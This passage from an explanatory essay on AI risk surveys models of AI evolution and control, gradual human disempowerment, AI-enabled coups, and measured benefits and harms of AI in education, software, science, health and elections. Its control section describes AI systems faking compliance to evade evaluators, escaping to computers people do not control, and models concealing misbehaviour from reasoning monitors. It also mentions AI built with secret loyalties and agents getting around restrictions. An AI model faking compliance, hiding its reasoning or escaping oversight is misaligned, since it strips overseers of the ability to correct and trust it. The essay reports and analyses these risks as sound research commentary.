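When AI is partly independent, luck strongly affects the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could restore more AI, which strengthened AI's incentive to help people and made the population grow further. A declining population had the opposite effect. All 1,000 simulations started from the same point, and in 52 percent of them the favoured share of help rose above what people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, AI suffered five failures in the first human generation, which slowed its growth and gave the human population time to increase. In a simulation where the human population declined, AI suffered only one such failure.

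### When control rewards the appearance of compliance

People can influence which AI systems spread before AI fails, by refusing to deploy a system or denying it computing power. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that reduces the growth of systems judged to be self-directed. A system can comply, remain self-directed and accept the penalty, only appear to comply, or escape to computers that people do not control.

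In the example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking compliance by 15 percent, and escaping by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten honest or self-directed systems but never detect faked compliance. The table shows each type's growth as a fraction of its growth without these reductions or penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
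| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty doesn't deter self-directed behaviour enough. A very strong one does, but it also penalises honest systems that evaluators misjudge, so faking compliance becomes the best strategy. Real compliance is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. If evaluators misjudged only one system in twenty, even a 100 percent penalty would not be too strong, though the margin would be small. Improving evaluation could therefore help more than increasing the penalty.

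This result assumes that fakes always pass, but there is some evidence that the danger is real. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but concealed it.

Even if control produces real compliance, that compliance may not last. If people lose the power to restrict AI, selection again favours whatever grows fastest. Compliance would then last only if people still gave helpful systems an advantage.

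### Whether AI evolves as organisms do

All these results depend on AI being subject to something like natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks's argument on this point, comparing AI development to domestication. Breeders choose which animals reproduce, often for docility, and AI developers likewise choose systems for traits they want. The more an intelligent agent directs the process, the less reason there is to expect selfish results, even in a competitive market. This reverses Butler's comparison, since here people domesticate the machines.

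In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts that natural selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in biology, but he disagrees with Hendrycks about whether this kind of selection shapes AI. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive rather than selfish, but warns that such AI may flatter its users and reinforce their unrealistic beliefs.

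Today's AI is more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. But developers choose systems that sell or score well in tests, and these may not be the ones that benefit people most. Hendrycks points out that a system can spread by merely appearing useful or by becoming hard to switch off. He also expects people to let AI do more of the design of new AI, and domestication protects people only while they control the breeding.

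Another reason for doubt is that Lo and Zhao's model assumes instances of a lineage decide independently whether to help, so that some are always insured. Copies of the same software may all behave alike. The lineage would then either always help or never help, and in the example at k = 0.02, never helping gives faster growth, as the first table shows. The favoured share drops from 0.25 to zero, and people decline instead of thriving. Lo and Zhao find in an appendix that such coordination makes help harder to sustain.

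Selection could also be too slow to matter much. In the example, a lineage that helps a quarter of the time takes about 95 cycles, or 24 to 95 years, to double in size relative to one that never helps. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of AI after human control ends, AI took a median of 12 to 45 human generations to approach the favoured share of help. Developers could redesign their systems many times in that period. The favoured share is therefore better evidence of the direction of selection over the long run than of how AI will behave in the coming decades.

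### Whether the models show that people would survive

The model's treatment of people is much less well supported than its treatment of AI. Lo and Zhao derive the favoured share of help from how lineages grow, but they only assume that self-directed AI reduces human population growth and helpful AI increases it. The required share of 0.2 depends entirely on the ratio of benefit to harm they chose. If self-directed AI did no harm, people would need no help, however selfish AI became. If AI's total effect on people had an upper limit, people's own growth might outweigh the harm. The argument that expanding industry would compete with people for land and energy gives some reason to expect harm, but no estimate of its size.

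Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. To see how often AI would help enough, they drew 400,000 combinations of values, assuming that AI could not restore itself and that people gave no rewards in normal cycles. The favoured share exceeded the required share in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. Adding a reward worth 20 percent of normal resources raised this to 36.4 percent. When they instead made failures more frequent, targeting more accurate, helping less demanding and the required share lower, the figure was 99.7 percent. These percentages are not probabilities that people will survive, because nobody knows which values are realistic. They are more useful as a guide to what might help, and they suggest that improving one thing is usually not enough.

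Chakraborty makes more optimistic assumptions. In this model, contact between people and AI benefits both sides from the start, while governance limits conflict and AI's growth. The simulations track people's viability, AI's development, governance and conflict. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a state in which both sides gained little. Domination was common when AI was highly developed at the start. An index of coexistence fell from 0.99 to 0.32 when governance was removed, and to 0.35 when there was too much governance, which stifled useful AI.

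Governance predictably helps in these simulations, since Chakraborty defines it as something that reduces conflict and restrains AI. Chakraborty also proves that society will settle into the same stable state from any starting point if these restraints are stronger than the mutual reinforcement between people and AI. But the paper calls any steady state a "coexistence equilibrium", even one in which people do badly. The simulated society ends up in three different states depending on where it starts, so it evidently does not meet the proof's condition. The model also leaves out Lo and Zhao's question of whether AI systems that help people would lose out to systems that don't.

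Neither model measures whether people keep influence over their own affairs. Lo and Zhao count people as coexisting with AI if both populations grow without limit, which could be true of Butler's well-kept livestock as well as of a free society. Population growth is also a poor measure of welfare, since many rich countries have birth rates too low to replace their populations.

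## How people could lose influence without a takeover

People could lose influence over society even if they kept all their legal rights and AI never sought power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have reliably served people only because they could not thrive without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI can fill these roles better or more cheaply, institutions could prosper while people do badly, and managers or ministers who insist on relying on people would fall behind those who don't.

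People could lose influence without anyone planning it. Humanity has no central authority, so *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines human control as a collective capacity to set goals and change them. Letting AI plan a hospital's shifts or draft a ministry's rules may be sensible in each case, but millions of such choices could together leave people unable to change course. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it.

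### The economy

Employers pay and train people because they need workers, and companies make what people want because people are their customers. AI could replace the workers first. People would then earn less and buy less, while AI companies bought more chips, electricity and land. The economy could therefore grow quickly even as it produced less and less for people. Two signs of this would be a falling share of national income paid in wages and a rising share of spending on expanding AI. A falling wage share would be weak evidence on its own, because trade or weaker unions can also cause it.

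Earlier machines did not have this effect. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) attributes this to electric communication, which made human brains more useful while motors replaced muscles. In the 20th century, large organisations therefore employed many more educated people to process information. This new middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can do the same office work, so a few people could run very large organisations. Employers would also have less reason to train workers, who can use new skills to demand higher pay. Myerson suggests taxing AI to subsidise education.

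The link between office work and democracy is plausible but uncertain. India, for example, became a democracy when most of its people were farmers.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey the law. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants who might refuse an order, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out. AI could reduce this dependence by bringing in revenue and doing much of the policing and administration. Signs of this would be a falling share of revenue from taxes on wages, officials who could no longer run a service without AI, and policies that stayed the same when public opinion changed.

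The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use, warns that states living on AI income would similarly lose their incentive to look after citizens. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little power to choose who governs. So the two countries are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they would become poor.

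Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. But it was a democracy long before it found oil, and its economy still needs its people's work. Its example gives some hope that strong institutions can survive a change in where a country's money comes from, but it doesn't show whether they would survive if people's work lost its value.

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30 percent, and AI then triples national income but halves wages. Voters' leverage could shrink as a result.

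| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike | 30% | 5% |
| Extra revenue if better schooling raises wages by 5% | 9 | 4.5 |

The strike figures include only the tax on wages. Before AI, a strike would also have idled factories and so reduced the tax on capital.

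If the schooling costs 8, it pays for itself before the change but not after. Once the change has happened, spending the same 8 on data centres would pay for itself if it raised income from capital by just 1 percent, so a finance minister who cared only about revenue would stop investing in people.

Voters can still elect someone who cares about more than revenue. The new government could replace all 300 of the lost wages and have 600 left, twice the original budget, so people could easily be richer than before. But suppose that five companies earn two thirds of the income from capital. They pay 60 percent of all taxes, as workers once did, and threatening to move abroad now gives them as much leverage as a general strike once gave workers. If a later government cut the payments that replaced wages, or cancelled an election, voters would have little bargaining power, especially if machines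 also did most of the policing.

States sometimes look after people whose work they don't need. Retired people pay little tax on wages and rarely strike, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. They also have working children, and most workers expect to retire, so a government that abandoned pensioners would anger people whose work it still needs. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if states needed almost no one's work.

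### Culture

Ideas survive by spreading from person to person, so a culture that left its members unable to feed themselves would eventually die out with them. AI could write books, recommend videos and provide companionship even if people did not stay healthy or productive, so ideas that harm people could last much longer. A sign of this would be people increasingly relying on AI for judgements about right and wrong as well as for entertainment.

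*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate whether each of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk was distortion of beliefs, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. Others later regretted sending messages drafted by AI, saying things like "it wasn't me".

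Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A change in who was giving ratings could explain this, so the trend is only weak evidence that AI was becoming more harmful. It is more worrying that users rated these conversations more favourably than average, because developers partly train AI on what users approve of. But the research measures individual conversations, and relying on AI in private life doesn't necessarily reduce someone's political influence. For example, a person who lets AI write their love letters can still vote. Society could also lose control of its institutions without a chatbot deceiving anyone.

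The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) that calling AI "superhuman" is already doing harm, because it encourages people to value human agency and autonomy less, whether the speaker is excited or frightened. She says today's systems lack consciousness, empathy and moral intelligence, so solving problems faster does not make them more than human. At a conference in 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio whether the word "superhuman" hides what people care about most in being human. If she is right, people might hand decisions to AI because they think less of themselves, even where AI decides no better than they do.

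Bengio could reply that "superhuman" describes how well a system performs a task, and that an employer can replace an accountant with software that feels nothing. That is a good reason to keep warning about AI's abilities, and Vallor agrees that powerful, unreliable AI needs much better governance. But the reply does not address her point about how the word affects people. Her account of that effect is plausible, though she does not measure it.

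### How losses in one area spread to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies replacing workers with AI would have the money and the motive to influence laws and public opinion in their favour, which would help them replace more workers and earn still more money. That could make it harder for people to use the state to protect their wages, or public opinion to protect the state. People who had lost their wages would also depend on the state for their income just as the state was becoming less dependent on them.

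*Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests that the spiral starts with culture, because people govern everything else by the values they learn from it. For example, voters who came to see human judgement as a source of error might not object when AI replaced officials. The paper cites social media algorithms as proof that AI can already shift elections, but the size of their effect is disputed.

Cheap persuasion could also make it harder for people to resist together. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support but doesn't know which policies it will want in future. A divided public helps this group because it can then get a new majority by changing only a few minds. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the group divides the public faster. If two groups compete, the result is less certain because each may prefer a united public that its rival would struggle to win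 over.

Economies, states and cultures might instead protect one another. Voters who still have influence could tax AI companies to fund independent journalism and education. Competition is the main reason to expect people to lose influence, because it rewards companies and countries for using whatever works best. That pressure is strong where AI is clearly better than people and rivals are close behind, but governments can weaken it by imposing the same rules on every company.

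### Whether people could stop it

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disputes that people would lose economic power. Even if nobody earned wages, he argues, people would still own the companies and the AI, so they would receive the income from capital. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them, or competition between easily copied systems might drive their pay down to the cost of running them. Davidson concludes that wealth would become concentrated, but that humans would still hold it. People would also still decide which films, news and AI companions succeeded, because they would have the money to pay for them.

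People could still receive income from capital, which is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would become poor, but most people own little capital. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. Without that option, people living entirely on investments would depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Culture also shapes what customers want, so their spending may not be an independent check on culture.

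Legal ownership also doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. However, British kings resisted losing this power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II was overthrown. If owners resisted as hard as those kings did, AI would have to defeat them, which would be a takeover.

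Voters could redistribute the income from AI, whoever owned it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes placing AI agents inside companies with human owners, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Governments could direct money to those who lose their jobs. In the example above, the state could afford generous payments. Ensuring that these payments continue is difficult, which is why *Position* calls for governments to tax AI before they lose their incentive to serve citizens.

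Money might not replace everything people get from work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay and benefits. Most said they would leave if guaranteed their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it to leave. The offer was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if the money were real. But the answers suggest that redistribution could keep people comfortable without replacing the purpose and company they found at work.

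Voters also have to understand what they are voting on. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models how people's jobs affect their ability to judge their government. AI's effect depends on whether it takes over specialists' narrow tasks or the work of coordinators, who see how those tasks fit together. People might become better judges of policy if they moved into coordination, but if AI did that work, voters could keep their formal power and become worse at using it.

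Past automation is some evidence against the whole argument, because people kept their political influence through two centuries of it. But people were still needed for other work, so this evidence is strongest if some important work continues to need them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI may be different because it automates thinking, can spread worldwide, has uses throughout the economy and matters for national security. Carvalho accepts that AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

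People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that worsens it but not feedback that could stop it, such as protest, political conflict and changing attitudes. He expects people's reactions to the prospect of the most advanced AI to cause major social disruption even before it arrives. Jacobs's survey gives this some support. Among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most in those who valued their work for more than the pay.

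Resistance makes a quiet, steady decline much less likely, but it may not restore people's influence. Angry voters could elect a government that blames foreigners and leaves AI alone. People who wait to resist until machines do most of the work will also have less leverage than they have now.

Perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI could help. Davidson argues that gradual problems give people time to respond, and that truthful AI assistants could warn them. Handing decisions to well-aligned AI might also be wise, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes making direct democracy practical by giving each citizen an AI agent as a political delegate. The agent could follow every vote in parliament, which almost no citizen has time to do.

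A delegate would protect people only if it represented them accurately, they could replace it, and the government had to act on its vote. Even if every citizen had an honest delegate, AI used inside a ministry might serve the ministry's interests. The findings on Claude also suggest that customers may not choose the most truthful assistant. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose control even if AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance that by 2100 humanity will have lost much of what it values.

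Davidson thinks this outcome is possible but guesses that it is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds the argument most convincing if AI is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. In his strongest version of the argument, about 20 leading AI companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down long-term risks. People come to accept that AI uses some resources for worthless purposes of its own. Those who object use AI less, so they earn less and own a shrinking share of the economy.

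In this version, even the rich could lose influence, but only if the misalignment lasted for years. Davidson doubts it would, because companies could set millions of AI systems to work on fixing it. Even if it were fixed, most people could still lose influence to the few who owned or controlled AI.

### Rule by a small group

A small group could reach a similar position much faster by seizing power. Forethought identifies three dangers: leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal only to them, someone could build secret loyalties into AI that others use, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to seize power in these ways.

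In a coup, somebody plans to exclude everyone else and keeps control afterwards. In gradual disempowerment, voters, owners and officials each give up influence for ordinary reasons, possibly leaving nobody in charge. Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier, because a population whose work and taxes no longer mattered would have less power to resist, and a ruler might no longer need soldiers.

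The remedies can conflict. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can control all of those systems. But if the suppliers compete by needing fewer people, this could speed up people's gradual loss of influence. Governments could reduce the conflict by requiring every supplier to leave certain decisions to people.

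## Benefits and harms of AI measured so far

Companies, governments and voters hand work to AI because they expect it to help. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested that expectation in classrooms, software companies and clinics. Their results give some idea of what people would lose by slowing AI down, and of the harm AI can do without trying to take control.

### What belongs in the comparison

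A *realised* effect has already happened and been measured against what would have happened without AI, while a *projected* effect is a forecast. Higher test scores in classes that used an AI tutor are a realised benefit, and a cure for most cancers is a projected one. The largest benefits and harms under discussion are nearly all projected. People who compare projected benefits only with realised harms will therefore almost always favour AI, and those who compare projected harms only with realised benefits will almost always oppose it.

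Average effects can hide who bears the losses. Suppose an AI service saves a million people $100 each and costs 50,000 others $1,000 each. The net gain is $50 million, or about $48 per person, but nobody has to compensate the 50,000 who lost money.

It also matters whether people can undo a loss. A school that regrets buying an AI tutor can stop using it next term, although a student who learned little that year may never catch up. Nobody can recover from extinction, and irreversible losses deserve extra caution because people can't learn from them and then repair the damage.

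These effects can't simply be added together. Test scores, litres of water and wrong answers about voting have no common unit. Economists can convert some of them into money, but that requires judging how much each is worth and to whom. Adding can also count the same benefit twice, for instance when a programmer writes more code and the company then releases more software. Researchers also measure what is easy to measure, so a harm may be missing from the total because nobody has studied it.

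### Learning

Some of the best evidence comes from education, because researchers can randomly choose which classes use AI. They usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread.

In late 2025, Google ran a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half of the mathematics classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that these classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a median student to the 60th percentile. Google equates this to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The plausible range for the gain is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, and the trial cannot separate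 the effect of AI from that of the devices and structured pair work that came with it.

Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. By Google's figures, a student one standard deviation above the average would gain about 0.45, while one equally far below it would gain only about 0.06. The tutor therefore raised the average but widened the gap between stronger and weaker students.

A longer trial in Tennessee found much smaller gains. In 18 middle schools, students in randomly chosen grades used the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during remedial lessons over two years. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) estimates a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried the tutor, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the sessions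 in which they made a mistake. The AI therefore probably contributed little to the gain. The programme cost about $15 per student per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs thousands.

An AI assistant appeared to lower students' grades at the University of Maryland. In autumn 2025, the university randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Across all courses, the difference was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate is less certain. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

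In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen doubts that the assistant caused this. He points out that only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever used it, and about 40 percent of those used it only once. If it harmed only its users, their grades must have fallen by almost two standard deviations on average (0.29 divided by 0.15), which is hard to believe. Access might have affected other students too, for example by making them feel freer to use ChatGPT, or the instructors in the two groups might have differed by chance. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, but it suggests that adding a chatbot to a course is not enough to improve it.

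A trial at 19 universities had a better result. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated clients to interview. They randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. But the researchers left out students in the AI classes who did not agree to share their data. If weaker students were less likely to agree, the true gain is smaller.

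Li and colleagues attribute the better result to letting instructors design the tools. But the Maryland instructors also had some control, since they chose the course materials and could change how the assistant answered. The larger difference may be that the instructors at the 19 universities had technical help and built AI into activities that students actually did. The Sierra Leonean teachers also made AI part of the lesson, while students in Maryland and Tennessee mostly had to decide for themselves whether to ask it for help.

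AI can be a good tutor when students use it. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and tested them on material from the GRE, the admission test for American graduate schools. Gains from AI and human tutors were equivalent, meaning that any difference was probably smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

Outside lessons, students can also use AI to avoid learning. According to FutureEd, the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning* found changes in how students did mathematics problems. The changes appeared only in problems that are easy to hand to AI, grew over nearly three years and disappeared when students were supervised. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, although the study was not a randomised trial.

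### Work

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so their work gives the clearest evidence about productivity. In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. It measured output by counting *pull requests*, sets of changes that a programmer submits for others to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that the company had nearly reached its target after ten months. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise.

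The developers chose when to start using AI, so other changes at the company may explain part of the increase. After accounting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 50 percent to AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so most companies should expect a smaller increase. Each human reviewer also had to handle twice as many pull requests, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

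AI tools can increase the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers by matching each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. Using all the main kinds of AI tool raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by 180 percent. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent. Three of the four app marketplaces they examined gained new apps faster than before, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

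Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As a simple illustration, suppose code and human effort matter equally at some stage:

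output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. AI could raise output much further only by also doing some of the work people do at that stage, or making them faster at it.

These results are better evidence about public software than about the economy as a whole. Demirer and colleagues do not cover software that companies use only internally, and they can judge quality only indirectly. A programmer who finishes early might also benefit in ways that counting releases would not measure.

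### Science and security

In mathematics, AI has produced results that experts had wanted for years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and experts needed months to check his 129 pages. Claude's proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. AI has also settled open questions, including the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture.

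Similar proofs can make software safer. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 widely available software libraries, work that would previously have taken experts years. The proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They rule out crashes under those conditions, but not every way an attacker could misuse the software.

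The same ability can also break security. HAWK was a proposed method for *digital signatures*, which let a computer check that a website or message is authentic. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review for a US government standard. In 2026 Claude found an attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Breaking the smallest version had seemed to take about 2⁶⁴ steps but now takes about 2³⁸, roughly 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break.

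HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their proposal on July 29, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery helped defenders by keeping governments and companies from relying on a system weaker than they thought. If they had already adopted it and a criminal had found the flaw first, the result could have been serious harm. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the finding as both evidence of AI's promise and a challenge for digital security.

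Whether AI's skill at cryptography helps or harms depends on who uses it first and how quickly others can repair what it breaks. Anthropic gave defenders an advantage by telling HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing it. But many governments and criminal groups can afford $100,000, and replacing a flawed system that millions of computers already use can take years.

### Health

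In Sweden's MASAI trial, one of the largest trials of AI in medicine, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every X-ray in the group without AI, while in the other group software marked suspicious areas and selected which X-rays needed two readers instead of one. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, without a significant rise in false alarms.

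Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms. A better test is how many cancers appear between screenings. In trial results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that AI did not make screening worse. The trial has not shown whether AI reduces deaths.

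Doctors may also lose skill by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced the software and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If the effect is real, patients could suffer whenever the software is unavailable, though practice without AI might restore the doctors' skill.

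The evidence for AI-designed drugs is weaker so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for treating a fatal scarring of the lungs and to design a drug, rentosertib. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave the drug or a placebo to 71 patients for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. This is promising, but the trial mainly tested safety, and only 18 patients received the highest dose. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the drug helps people live longer or better.

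### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total. It projects about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centres, including those that store photographs or stream films, so they overstate what AI uses today. But AI is a major reason for the expected growth.

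In a report for the US Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and projected that they would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. It also estimated that data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, mostly for cooling, which is roughly the household use of 600,000 Americans. Generating their electricity consumed about another 800 billion litres.

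National totals are a poor measure of local harm. A data centre may cause no water shortage in a wet region but compete with farms and homes for water in a dry one. People elsewhere who use the AI get the benefit, which is one reason new data centres have become a subject of local votes. Some harms are also easier to undo than others. A company can stop drawing water from a river, but carbon dioxide from a gas-fired power station will warm the climate for centuries.

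### Information about voting

AI can help citizens find out how to vote, but it can also mislead them. Before the US elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

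Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers on elections.

The test measured wrong answers but not how many votes were lost because of them. Some voters would have checked the answer elsewhere, and some errors would not have mattered. But if someone loses their vote by going to the wrong place or missing a deadline, they can't get it back after the election. Companies can still correct the chatbot before the next one.

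### Amodei's projection

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) argues that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. This progress might include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. Amodei also hopes for economic growth of about 20 percent a year in developing countries and for better public services.

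Amodei counts these years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could come as early as 2026. If it arrived in 2027, his deadline for medicine would fall between 2032 and 2037. The fact that cancer is still common therefore does not disprove the essay, but the small benefits measured so far do not confirm it either.

| Projection | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software | Strong in mathematics; in software, AI writes much more code, but releases have risen less |
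| Decades of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | Better screening and a promising small drug trial, but no evidence yet of progress on this scale |
| Growth of about 20 percent a year in developing countries | None yet; a gain in school mathematics in one district of Sierra Leone is at most an early step |
| AI that improves public services and informs citizens | Mixed; chatbots can explain how to vote but still make serious errors |

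Amodei expects people and the physical world to slow AI down, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take time to run, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore projects 5 to 10 years for medicine instead of a few months. The findings on software support this, since human work limited what companies could do with much more code. He is also less confident that AI will reduce inequality than that it will produce inventions. The Sierra Leonean trial gives some reason for that caution, because the students who most needed help gained least.

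### What present effects say about more capable AI

Today's evidence is most useful for showing what determines whether AI helps. Results in education varied with how teachers used AI and whether students did the work themselves. The HAWK discovery was useful because the people who made it warned those who could act on it. The effects of more capable AI will probably also depend on who uses it and how.

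The sizes of the effects are a much poorer guide, because the Maryland assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and most of the other trials also began before the strongest models of late 2026 existed. A better AI tutor might notice when a student is stuck without waiting for a question. A better coding system might review code as well as write it, and then the limits that Demirer and colleagues measured would no longer apply.

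Present benefits are also weak evidence about the risk of takeover, because nearly all of these studies involve systems that people could switch off and that had little to gain from resisting. OpenAI's reports of agents that got around their restrictions are more relevant to that risk. The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence of safety. Even if AI had a 1 percent chance of causing one each year, there would be a 96 percent chance of four years without one.

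Larger benefits may also require people to give up some control. Human reviewers slow software releases, but they are also the most likely to notice when an AI system has done something wrong. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more code than human review within months of the new target. The number of pull requests measured the extra output but not the loss of human checking.

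## How much risk of extinction the benefits could justify

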